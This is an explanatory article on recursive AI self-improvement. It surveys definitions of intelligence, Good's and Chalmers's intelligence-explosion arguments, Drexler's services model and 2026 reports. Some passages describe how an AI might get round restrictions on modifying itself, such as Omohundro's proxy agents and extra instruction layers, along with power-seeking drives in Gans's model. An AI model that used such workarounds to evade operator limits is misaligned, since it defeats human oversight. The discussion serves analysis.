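# The boundary between intelligent and self-improving AI systems, and whether capabilities can be studied without enabling recursive self-improvement

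## What intelligence, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement mean

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves itself, or builds a better successor, in a way that also increases its ability to make the next improvement. The idea dates from the 1960s. In 2026 it became a subject of company announcements, as developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI began to report how much of their own research their models were doing. Designing AI is intellectual work, so a system able to do any intellectual work could presumably do that too, which makes it hard to distinguish a merely capable system from a self-improving one. Where the line falls depends largely on how people define "intelligence", "improvement" and "self", and researchers have not agreed on a definition of any of these terms.

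### How a present-day model is built

A language model such as Anthropic's Claude is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the word that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then train the network further on examples of good answers and on tasks with checkable results, such as code that has to pass a test. No one writes the weights by hand or can read them the way a programmer reads source code.

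When training ends, developers usually freeze the weights and run the same network for every user. A conversation gives the network more text to work from but doesn't change the weights. Engineers turn the model into an agent by adding ordinary code that passes its output to tools, feeds the results back in, and repeats until the task is complete. Some agents also keep notes between sessions. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, coding agents now write code, check it in a terminal and merge it into a company's software, sometimes with almost no human review.

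"Improving itself" can therefore mean quite different things. An agent might save a note on which command runs a project's tests, and work faster the next day with the same weights. It might edit the code that wraps it, for instance to retry failed steps. It might start a training run that changes its own weights. The current debate about RSI is mostly about a fourth case, in which the agent improves the code, data or tests that engineers will use to build the next model. This benefits the agent's successor but leaves the agent itself unchanged.

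### Three accounts of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An "agent" here is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions in response. Their formal measure is a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The symbol π stands for the agent and μ for an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter use this weighting to build in Occam's razor, the preference for simple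 hypotheses. Nobody can compute K exactly, so in practice researchers can only approximate the measure.

By this standard, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue ranks below a very crude learning program. The program keeps a table of observations, actions and the rewards that followed, takes the best-looking action nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random. It ranks higher because it learns simple patterns in almost any environment, while Deep Blue only plays chess.

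Legg and Hutter place no limits on what goes on inside the agent. Formally, π is a rule that takes the whole history so far and gives the next action (or the probability of each action). A system whose code and weights never change can score well if its actions depend on that history in the right way. When discussing an older definition of intelligence, "the capacity to acquire capacity", Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child learns quickly but can do less. They treat this as a question of how long the agent gets to learn before it must perform. Learning counts in their account only through the rewards it eventually brings.

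Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that performance alone is the wrong measure of intelligence. With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, an experimenter can produce any level of skill at a given task, so the score reveals little about how the system would handle something new. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, after allowing for its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled.

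Chollet's formal version distinguishes an intelligent system from the "skill programs" it generates, though people often call both "the AI." The system has an internal state, a function that generates a skill program for the task at hand, and a self-update function that changes the internal state after each piece of feedback. A skill program is a frozen version of what the system can do at one moment. In Chollet's example, the algorithm that generates and trains a game-playing network is the intelligent system, and the finished network is only a skill program. Under this definition, a language model's intelligence lies in the training process rather than in the frozen weights that answer users.

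The fit is not perfect. Chollet allows a skill program some working memory and ability to adapt within its task, and he calls the separation a conceptual device. An agent with frozen weights that keeps notes and revises its methods from week to week seems to fall on both sides of it. Chollet tests for intelligence with the ARC-AGI puzzles, which he designed to be easy for people and resistant to memorization. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. This criticism seems to apply more to the puzzles than to the idea of measuring how efficiently a system learns.

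*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. This means the system has finite capacity, must respond in real time, and must accept tasks nobody prepared it for. A program that sorts a list is not intelligent by this definition, because it follows a procedure that someone fixed in advance. Wang writes that the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability". He also faults Legg and Hutter for leaving out resource limits, arguing that most people would not consider an agent intelligent if it checked every possibility and picked the best.

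Chollet and Wang thus put learning, which is a kind of self-change, into intelligence from the start. It is a modest kind, though. Wang's adaptation refers to effort more than to outcome, as *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) also points out, so a system may adjust sensibly to its past, meet a different future and do worse. And the machinery that does the learning may stay put. In NARS, the reasoning system that Wang designed, beliefs and skills change all the time while the rules of inference are mostly built in. Chollet's self-update function likewise changes the system's state and not the function itself. (A state can hold a program, however, so nothing in the formalism excludes a system that learns a better way of learning.)

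Some definitions make improvement part of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes Schank's "Intelligence means getting better over time" and another that requires an artificial general intelligence to be able to improve its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning. Under the second definition, every artificial general intelligence is a self-improving system. If general intelligence means only the ability to learn and perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, it remains an open question whether every such system is self-improving.

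### Self-modification, self-improvement and recursion

Self-modification is any change that a system makes to its own code, weights or memory, whether or not the change improves the system. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of computer viruses that alter their own code to evade detection software. The underlying algorithm stays the same.

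A system improves itself when it changes itself or its successor in a way that raises performance. Yampolskiy's standard case is the genetic algorithm, a program that produces many variants of a solution or of its own settings, scores them against a measure the programmer chose, keeps the best and starts again from those. The settings get better, but the procedure that produces and scores them usually doesn't, and the easy gains come early.

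"Performance" needs a measure, and for a program with one job, speed or error rate will do. But as Yampolskiy notes, a general-purpose system may get better in one area and worse in another, which makes it unclear whether the new version is an improvement. Wang doubts that anyone can meaningfully discuss an AI "improving its own intelligence" until the phrase has a clear interpretation. This is a fair worry and a reason to speak of performance on stated tasks instead.

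Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is self-improvement that also raises the ability to make further improvements. In Yampolskiy's phrase, the system "gets better at getting better". Suppose a model discovers a better way to select training data. Engineers use this method to train a successor, which is a better researcher and finds a selection method that the first model would have missed. If the discovery had only made the successor better at translating French, that would still count as self-improvement, but it wouldn't help the successor make further improvements.

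Repetition alone is not enough to make self-improvement recursive either. A compiler turns source code into instructions a machine can run, and an optimizing compiler can process its own source code. Yampolskiy supposes that the first pass might make the compiler 20 per cent more efficient and the second 3 per cent, with the gains falling to zero after a few more. He also doesn't count a system as recursive if it just acquires more memory of the kind it already has; it would have to engineer a faster type of memory. He describes "truly" recursive systems as free of diminishing returns, which is a much stronger condition than the definition needs. A system could meet the definition by improving its ability to improve for several generations, even if it then ran out of improvements to make.

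Whether improvement is recursive also depends on what counts as the "self". An entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes human progress as self-improvement that is not recursive, because people pass on knowledge and tools while their brains stay much as they were fifty thousand years ago. That conclusion requires treating the brain as the self. Someone who counted the whole of civilization would call the progress recursive, because better science helps people do more science. Software raises a similar difficulty. Yampolskiy observes that RSI could replace most of a system's code from one generation to the next, and that such a system might be better described as trying to create a different system that serves the same goals. This is normal for language models, since developers usually train a new model and retire the old one.

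### The ultraintelligent machine, seed AI and two senses of "RSI"

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account of recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so it was not mainly a warning.

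Good's machine starts out more intelligent than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "seed AI" for a system that could start with much less intelligence. In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky described it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry adds that the rewriting happens without human intervention, and that the program might begin with minimal intelligence and reach the human level or beyond after many rounds. According to the Alignment Forum entry, neural networks would probably find it harder to improve themselves than seed AIs would. Today's models are neural networks, and most of their abilities are stored in weights that they cannot read as source code. But they can write and test the code that trains other networks, so a model can work on its successor without understanding itself in Yudkowsky's sense.

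That possibility has led companies to define "RSI" differently. Some apply the term whenever AI contributes anything to improving AI models, and others only when AI does the job fully autonomously, as Huamani and Ortutay of the Associated Press reported in September 2026 in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* RSI in the loose sense is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told them that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Anthropic uses the strict sense. Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* quotes its definition as an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor".

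"RSI has begun" and "RSI does not exist" can therefore both be true. OpenAI has written that it sees "early signs" of RSI in today's systems. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes this but calls RSI distant, because it uses the term for systems that oversee, design and engineer their own improvements in a continuing loop. Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's model research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a given task from a high-level instruction. Because humans supervise this work, it counts as RSI only in the loose sense. OpenAI itself uses "full RSI" for something it does not yet know how to reach safely.

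"Full RSI" is a useful name for the strict case, in which AI designs and builds its successor with no human involvement. The loose case is better called AI research automation, meaning that AI systems do work that human researchers and engineers used to do. This automation becomes recursive when the successor is better at the work than its predecessor, even if people still supervise every step. Checking whether that is happening requires looking at the whole improvement loop, meaning the models, people, computing power, data and tests through which one generation of AI helps produce the next.

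Even when people agree on definitions, they can disagree about the facts. Thickstun says that attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems have so far brought minor gains and no big creative leaps, while Anthony Aguirre, president of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, thinks companies are now much closer to making such leaps.

Three questions remain. If learning is already part of intelligence, is there a conceptual line between intelligent systems and self-improving ones? Can researchers experiment with capable models without crossing that line, when their findings may help someone build the next model? And can a company or legislature define the line in a rule clearly enough for others to check whether a developer has crossed it?

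## Does general intelligence imply the ability to improve itself?

Good's remark that designing machines is an intellectual activity contains most of an argument that any general intelligence would also improve itself. With the missing steps filled in, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A general intelligence can do any intellectual task that people can do.
2. Designing AI systems is an intellectual task that people can do.
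3. The system has access to what the work requires, such as code, computing power and data.
4. The system has a reason to do the work, either its own or its operator's.
5. Therefore the system will improve AI, including itself.

Good moves more or less directly from what such a machine can do to what will happen. But a very intelligent program could run on a disconnected computer, or spend all its time answering tax questions, without improving anything. So his conclusion depends heavily on the premises about access and reasons, and neither follows from the system's intelligence.

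### "Any intellectual task"

If general intelligence means the ability to do any intellectual task that people can do, it matters which people are meant. If it only means the ability to learn a wide range of tasks, nearly every adult qualifies, but very few adults could design a better neural network than the current ones. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) estimates that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, though he adds that IQ tests measure only skills that correlate with the ability to innovate, not the ability itself. He also notes that roughly 1 per cent of people become scientists or engineers, and suggests that the average individual mind may fall just short of what open-ended self-improvement takes. A machine as capable as an average person would therefore count as a general intelligence but would not be very good at AI research.

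The argument that general intelligence implies the ability to self-improve works only if general intelligence means the ability to do any intellectual task that any person, including the most able researchers, can do. One can define it that way, but the definition then already includes AI research, and the argument only restates part of it. Whether a particular system fits the definition remains open.

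Test scores don't easily settle whether an AI system can improve itself. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes a "linear model", often assumed in discussions of AI progress, that places all intelligent beings on a single scale from less to more intelligent. It argues that an excellent result on one type of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't justify assuming broad abilities elsewhere. This is right if abilities don't fit on a single scale, and in that case a silly mistake doesn't prove that broad abilities are missing either. A model might write excellent code but have poor judgment about which experiments are worth running, or be a strong AI researcher but fail at things a child can do. Testing research ability directly makes more sense than inferring it from a general score.

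### Building an equal and building something better

To improve itself, an AI system must be able to design something more capable than itself, whereas people usually design AI systems less capable than people. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) states Good's argument more carefully and makes this requirement explicit. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something stops these systems from using their capacities.

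The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people made the AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at conceiving children doesn't make them more intelligent. Brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a brain, has a similar problem. Past a certain point, making the simulation more accurate only copies the same mind more faithfully. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, because engineers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm and then run it for longer.

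Brain emulation shows how a general intelligence might be unable to improve itself. Suppose engineers emulate the brain of a talented neuroscientist. The emulation can do whatever she could do, including research on emulation, but its best work in that field would make copies of brains more accurate without making the minds more capable. Chalmers expects that emulations would help people find another route to greater intelligence fairly soon, since they could run on faster hardware or in large groups, and researchers could modify them. That seems likely, but the improvement would then come from the new method. Language models don't face this obstacle, because developers make them by machine learning, a process they have kept finding ways to improve.

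Hall argues that if humans can eventually build an AI that is their intellectual equal, that AI can build its own equal, since it can do whatever they can. But it doesn't follow that either can improve without limit, a hypothetical ability that Hall calls "universality" and does not assume humans have. Chimpanzees clearly lack it. They learn a great deal, but would never build a chimp-level AI however long they worked on it. Humans learn rapidly in childhood and then level off.

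Some notation from Chalmers helps to keep these abilities apart. Let G(x) be how much of some ability, such as programming, a system x has. Let G′(x) be the highest level of that ability among all the systems that x is able to create. Then:

- x can build its equal if G′(x) is at least as high as G(x);
- x can build something better than itself if G′(x) > G(x).

For the improvement to continue, G′ must rise with G. If y has 10 per cent more of the ability than x, the best system y can create must be at least 10 per cent better than the best x can create. Chalmers calls a version of this assumption the "proportionality thesis" and considers it the argument's most crucial assumption.

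Suppose x builds y, and G(y) = δ · G(x), where δ is greater than 1. By proportionality, G′(y) ≥ δ · G′(x). Since x was able to build y, G′(x) ≥ G(y). So G′(y) ≥ δ · G(y), which means y can build a system that exceeds y by the same ratio, and the argument repeats for each later system. If proportionality fails, a 10 per cent gain might lead to gains of 5 per cent and then 2.5 per cent, or to none. But even a single step from x to a better y is self-improvement, so a system can be able to improve itself without Hall's universality or compounding gains.

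The philosopher David Thorstad objects that Chalmers conflates design capability with intelligence, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The objection is fair when Chalmers's argument is about intelligence, and Chalmers himself lists the possibility that more intelligent systems might not be better designers. He can avoid the objection by letting G stand for the ability to program or to design AI, but then the argument is no longer about general intelligence, because a system would qualify by being good at designing AI, whatever else it can or can't do.

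An opponent could still accept that humans will build a machine as intelligent as themselves but deny that either humans or the machine could ever build a more intelligent one. The upper limit on what humans can design would then have to be exactly human intelligence. Chalmers finds this implausible. It would be an odd coincidence, though it is logically possible.

### Chollet's objection from surroundings

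Two years before he published his account of intelligence as learning efficiency, Chollet attacked the whole argument in an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky quotes and answers much of it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.)

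Chollet mainly argues that a brain is only one part of a larger system that includes a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. A clever child who grew up in the jungle would not become a scientist, and people with exceptionally high IQs don't solve exceptional numbers of major problems. Chollet concludes that nobody can raise an agent's intelligence indefinitely by adjusting its brain alone, just as a factory can't raise its output indefinitely by speeding up the conveyor belt. He likewise argues that no individual can build an AI more intelligent than a person, though civilization might over a long period, with the help of books, mathematics and computers. He thinks future AIs will be no more able than people to surpass themselves single-handedly.

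He also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems, and infers that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky answers with a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, a rule that goes back to Laplace gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, for instance, the rule gives heads a probability of 151/227, or about two thirds. If every sequence of tosses were equally likely, the rule would on average do no better than guessing. But it soon adapts to a coin with any fixed bias, while a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 only suits coins with that bias. A person is more general still, and would also notice if heads and tails alternated. This answers the appeal to the theorem, because the theorem averages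 over every conceivable world, while AI researchers only have to work in one that has patterns.

Chollet's point about civilization is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky replies that it holds only if no single agent can get much further on a problem than human civilization has. Chess and Go are counterexamples. AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go from scratch in three days by playing against itself, and far surpassed human players, who had centuries of recorded games to learn from. Yudkowsky also argues that groups of humans pool their abilities inefficiently, citing a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online.

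These examples show more about games than about AI research. Go has fixed rules, and a program can play an enormous number of games cheaply and find out immediately who won. An idea in AI research may take an expensive training run to test, and researchers may disagree about what the result means. Yudkowsky grants that someone might argue for a sharp distinction between games and AI research, but he sees only problems of increasing generality.

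Hall starts from a view close to Chollet's and reaches the opposite conclusion. He too thinks that open-ended learning belongs most clearly to the scientific community. Individuals forget, die and become set in their ways, while science as a whole keeps replacing its assumptions and has no obvious ceiling. But if engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, he argues, they can build a community of them. On this view Chollet's objection raises the requirements without making self-improvement impossible. It would take many systems at the level of research scientists, so Hall expects any takeoff to be slower than other writers have imagined. (He also expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. Programming has instead turned out to be one of the things language models do best.)

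An operator can choose whether to give a program much of what Chollet counts as surroundings, such as books, mathematics, computers and the internet.

### Access to code, computing power and oneself

Humans are the clearest example of general intelligence, yet even the most expert neuroscientist can't rewire her own brain. General intelligence evidently doesn't guarantee the access needed to modify oneself. But humans also lack the necessary knowledge, so they aren't a clean example of missing access alone. Even if a surgeon could move any synapse at will, nobody could tell her which ones to move to make the patient more intelligent.

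Chalmers distinguishes having a capacity from manifesting it. He uses "defeater" for anything that keeps a system from using its capacity to create intelligent systems, such as disasters, shortages of resources, lack of motivation or active prevention. He admits that the boundary is blurry, because a system that lacks resources can be described either as having a capacity it can't use or as never having had the capacity.

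A rough way to test whether a model lacks the ability to improve itself or only the access is to give it access and change nothing else. For example, a developer could give a language model an account on a training cluster while keeping its weights frozen. If the model finds a way to make training more efficient, it already had the ability and lacked only access. If it wastes the computing time, it also lacked something else.

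An operator can also grant different kinds of access separately. A company might let a model propose changes to the code that trains its successor but give it no way to alter its own weights. The company might also run the same model in a customer-service product, where it can only reply to customers' questions.

Blocking one route to self-improvement may do little to prevent it. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagines a system that feels nauseous whenever it changes its own source code. The system could still build other agents to run the modified computations, or add a layer of instructions on top of its basic code and change only that layer. He considers it hopeless to try to stop such systems from improving themselves.

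But his workarounds all depend on some other kind of access. Building proxy agents requires the ability to start new programs, and maintaining an extra layer requires the ability to store things. The example is good evidence that an aversion to editing one's own code is a weak restriction, but weaker evidence that every restriction would fail. It also suggests that ability and access are not fully independent, since a more capable system is more likely to find a gap its operator overlooked.

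### Drexler's distributed alternative

The conclusion that an intelligent system will improve "itself" suggests a single agent that both makes the improvements and benefits from them. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) instead describes recursive improvement as taking place across the whole process of AI research and development. AI systems can take over more and more of the tasks in that process. One system might search for better network designs, for example, while another prepares data and a third tests the results. Developers use the improvements to build the next round of systems, which do the same tasks better.

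In this arrangement, no component has to rewrite itself or be generally intelligent. The collection of services is general as a whole, and it includes the service of developing new ones. Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services". He also separates learning from competence, much as Chollet separates an intelligent system from the skill programs it generates. Agents are one kind of product the process can create, but Drexler doesn't think progress depends on them. He expects strongly self-modifying agents to become easier to build but less useful, because by then the world would probably already have superintelligent-level services. A later update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, keeps this position but still treats the emergence of such agents as a concern.

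Practice since 2019 partly fits Drexler's account, because the models that do research at AI companies mostly work on their successors, alongside human engineers. But developers haven't relied mainly on many narrow services. They tend to use one general-purpose model for many research tasks, changing its instructions and tools. General models can evidently take part in the distributed process he describes.

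Under his proposal, the access premise requires only that a system have access to some part of the process that produces the next system, and different systems can have access to different parts. A system can therefore contribute to recursive improvement without access to its own weights or source code.

### Reasons to improve

Omohundro (2008) argues that almost all AIs would have a drive to improve themselves. A system that looks ahead picks the actions it expects to serve its goals best. Some changes to its own software would help it reach those goals, and because the changes last, their benefits accumulate over its entire future. A chess program, for example, would gain from a better search algorithm in every later game. Omohundro recognizes that many other changes would work against the system's goals, so he also expects it to study itself to tell which changes would help.

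This reasoning applies to systems that plan over a long period and count future success as a benefit. A translation program that handles each sentence separately gains nothing from being better next year. Drexler also argues that not every intelligent system seeks goals in the relevant sense, and that not every goal leads to the same intermediate aims. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that more resources or freedom of action might help a system achieve some other objective, but that this doesn't imply every capable AI must seek power. The claim about "almost all AIs" is therefore too broad unless "AI" means only long-term planners.

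Even a long-term planner might have reasons not to improve itself. Chalmers suggests that highly intelligent systems might not want to create successors, perhaps because people designed them that way or because they realize that successors would not be in their interests. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans formally models the second possibility, using the thought experiment of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

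In the model, a more powerful agent can take everything that a weaker agent owns, and the paperclip AI starts with no power. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specializes in gaining power. He says that an agent faces a control problem with a new AI when:

- the agent and the new AI have different interests;
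- the new AI's ideal amount of resources exceeds what the agent and everyone weaker hold together;
- the new AI is more powerful than the agent.

The paperclip AI faces the same problem that humans may face with it. If it switched on an AI devoted to power, that AI would use all its resources to gain more power and hand none back. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips instead of some, so it leaves the other AI switched off. It might try to avoid this by giving the other AI the goal of handing over resources, but Gans argues that the other AI could never be sure it had finished and would keep accumulating power in case it needed more.

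The result applies only to some kinds of self-improvement. Gans finds that the same AI would switch on AIs that specialize in research, because they don't gain power directly and the original AI can withhold resources from them. They research better ways to make paperclips, but building them is already a case of AI creating AI. His conclusion also fails for what he calls an "integrated" AI, which could change itself and still bind the new version to its original goals. Outside the model, research and power are hard to separate, since a research system that became very good at breaking into computers would have gained power.

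A system's motives may not matter much to the argument about self-improvement, because an operator can tell it to do the work. A model can follow an instruction to make a training program faster without having any preference about its successors. In Effective Altruism's 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler predicted that developers would "pounce" on advances in learning techniques and fold them into AI research and development. Claude does work of this kind in Anthropic's model research.

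Operators can also decline to develop more advanced AI. Chalmers considers motivational obstacles the most likely, including legal, financial and military efforts to prevent such development. He doubts that prevention would work indefinitely. A defender of the argument might add that one advanced system that greatly values creating better successors would be enough for improvement to continue. Chalmers accepts this if that system comes first, but otherwise earlier systems may be able to control it.

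### What general intelligence does imply

The argument holds only in a conditional form. A system will probably improve AI if it can do AI research about as well as the teams that do it now, the method that produced it still has room for improvement, it has the necessary code, computing power and data, and either an operator assigns it the work or its own goals favor it. It may well improve a successor rather than itself. A system that is generally intelligent in the strong sense, which includes expert research, has the ability to improve AI, but one that is generally intelligent only in the weaker sense of handling a wide range of tasks has just the potential to acquire that ability.

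Sienicki and Sienicki write that a system's effects depend on what it can do, what it is allowed to do, who uses it and which safeguards surround it. For example, a company might run the same model in a shopping assistant, on an isolated machine where testers ask it to speed up an old training program, and on the company's research cluster with instructions to improve the next model. The testers give the model limited access and may discard the result, while on the research cluster its work enters an improvement loop. The model has the same general intelligence in all three cases, and nobody could tell them apart by inspecting its weights, because self-improvement depends on the whole arrangement around the model.

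General intelligence may not be necessary either. Chalmers points out that a system far below the human level could start the same process if it were able to improve itself or design better systems, although in 2010 he did not think it obvious that any such system would exist.

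## Which existing systems count as self-improving

Programs far below human level have improved parts of themselves for decades. Some tune their own settings or learn by playing games against themselves, and in recent years language-model agents have begun to rewrite the code that runs them. Researchers seldom dispute what a particular program does, but they disagree about which of these programs, if any, show recursive self-improvement. This is mostly because they use different criteria, such as how deep a change goes, who judges it to be an improvement, whether it lasts, and how much of the work people still do.

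### What each classification measures

Yampolskiy classifies programs by how deeply they change themselves, with three levels: self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement (RSI). To reach the highest level, a system must be able to replace its original algorithm with a completely different one, and do so more than once, with each new version better than the original at optimizing later versions. In 2015 he knew of no working software that could do this. He also distinguishes direct RSI, in which the system makes every change itself, from indirect RSI, in which it works with people or other AI systems. His treatment of indirect RSI is a little unsettled, since he calls computer scientists who build better AI with better software tools a limited version of it, but adds that this isn't really self-improvement while the scientists themselves stay the same.

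*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) gives more weight to who or what judges the change. It surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorts them by what the system improves and by how closed the loop is. The system may improve its behavior in use, its weights through further training, its evaluator, or the research process itself. An evaluator is anything that scores a candidate, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a human rater. How closed the loop is depends on whether a person reviews each change, only audits the results, or takes no part.

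Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish "bounded self-refinement" from "open-ended" recursive self-improvement (RSI). Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed external evaluator. Open-ended RSI also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed external check. Nearly all the papers they examine describe bounded systems, usually ones with automatic scoring and a human auditor. They also found that self-improvement works best where the evaluator is most reliable, and that formal proof checkers are the most reliable evaluators and a model's opinion of its own work the least. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) similarly reports that 69 per cent of the 45 systems it covers judge their improvements against something a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. Both counts come from published research, so they are weak evidence of what companies do internally.

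Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, look for a form of self-reference. They start from John von Neumann's idea that machines below some critical complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build equals or better. Von Neumann linked this threshold to self-reproduction, for which a machine needs a working part and a description of itself. In software, the mathematics behind this is Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any computable procedure Q that takes two inputs, there is a program p such that, for every input y,

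φₚ(y) = Q(p, y)

The left side is what p does given y, and the right side is what Q does given y and the code of p. So if Q inspects a program and proposes a change, some program p does this to its own code. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself and then modifies itself. They call this ability introspection and propose it as a necessary condition for complete, autonomous RSI.

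To count as self-improving, a language model on its own would need an adequate description of its weights and the machinery that runs them, and the authority to change both. Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that any current model has these. They call today's models "quasi-introspective" because they can monitor their own reasoning to some extent. They present this as an assessment of current designs, not as something the theorem proves.

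The condition makes sense for a single system that rewrites all of itself. It is less convincing for an improvement loop, since a model can work on its successor without a full description of itself. Whether a system meets the condition also depends on which part one examines. An agent can usually read all the code wrapped around its model, which gives it a full description of that part, but it has no comparable description of the weights.

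Zhang and colleagues also apply Yampolskiy's levels, and put nearly all current language models and agents at the middle one. They call that level "weak RSI", whereas Yampolskiy called it weak self-improvement and reserved "recursive" for the highest level.

Google DeepMind's researchers hardly draw a line at all. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, define recursive improvement as AI helping its own research and development, which produces better AI, which helps the research further. They ask how the improvement travels from one generation to the next, and describe three mechanisms that they compare with human evolution:

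- **Code and design** ("genetic"). AI produces better network designs, training algorithms or chips for the next systems.
- **Data** ("memetic"). AI produces proofs, tools, notes or worked answers that save effort later, either because a system looks them up or because developers train the next model on them.
- **Many agents** ("cooperative"). Agents specialize, which frees resources, and the group spends those resources on more agents and further specialization.

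They distinguish specialization from the effect of knowledge by pointing out that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he'd had to farm or hunt for his food, whatever books he owned. They doubt that today's groups of agents gain much from specialization, since most of the benefit seems to come from running many similar agents in parallel. But they think weak loops of the other kinds are arguably already running, including automated searches for better network designs and training settings. This account sensibly describes how improvement spreads, but it excludes little, because nearly every AI laboratory now has some system that meets the description.

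In September 2026, Duan and colleagues from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere published a preprint called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. It defines five levels of autonomy, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. At the lowest level, AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. At the second, it chooses how to improve itself. At higher levels, it decides what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after deployment, and at the fifth it keeps refining the methods of improvement themselves. Improvements must outlast a single task and pass to successor systems. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the Oxford researcher Kayla Blomquist says that the preprint describes a gradual transfer of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious "last"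 model built by humans.

Autonomy and recursion can come apart, however. Improvement can be recursive under close human supervision, and an AI might rewrite its own learning method without any human help and become no better at learning. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of research on robots, separates what a system can do from the process that improves it, which it writes as φ. In ordinary learning the process stays the same:

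φₜ₊₁ = φₜ

A robot that practices grasping gets better at it but keeps learning in the same way, whereas recursion requires a change to φ. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses nearly the same criterion, which is whether a change the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. If the rules for proposing, choosing and testing changes stay fixed, the survey classes the system as a precursor to RSI.

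To test whether a system meets this criterion, researchers could train two identical robots for the same number of hours, one with the original process and the other with the revised process, and compare the gains. Because both robots start with the same abilities, a difference in gains would point to the process as the cause. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) calls for an independent evaluator to make such comparisons under controlled conditions. For its highest level, it also requires each update to yield a larger gain than the one before. This is a condition on the strength of the loop, and recursion does not require it.

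In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organization, classify activities relevant to recursive self-improvement. They report that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Those two activities make a practical dividing line, since an outsider could in principle check for them without knowing how the system works inside. The finding covers only disclosed systems, and companies choose what to disclose.

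### Seven hard cases

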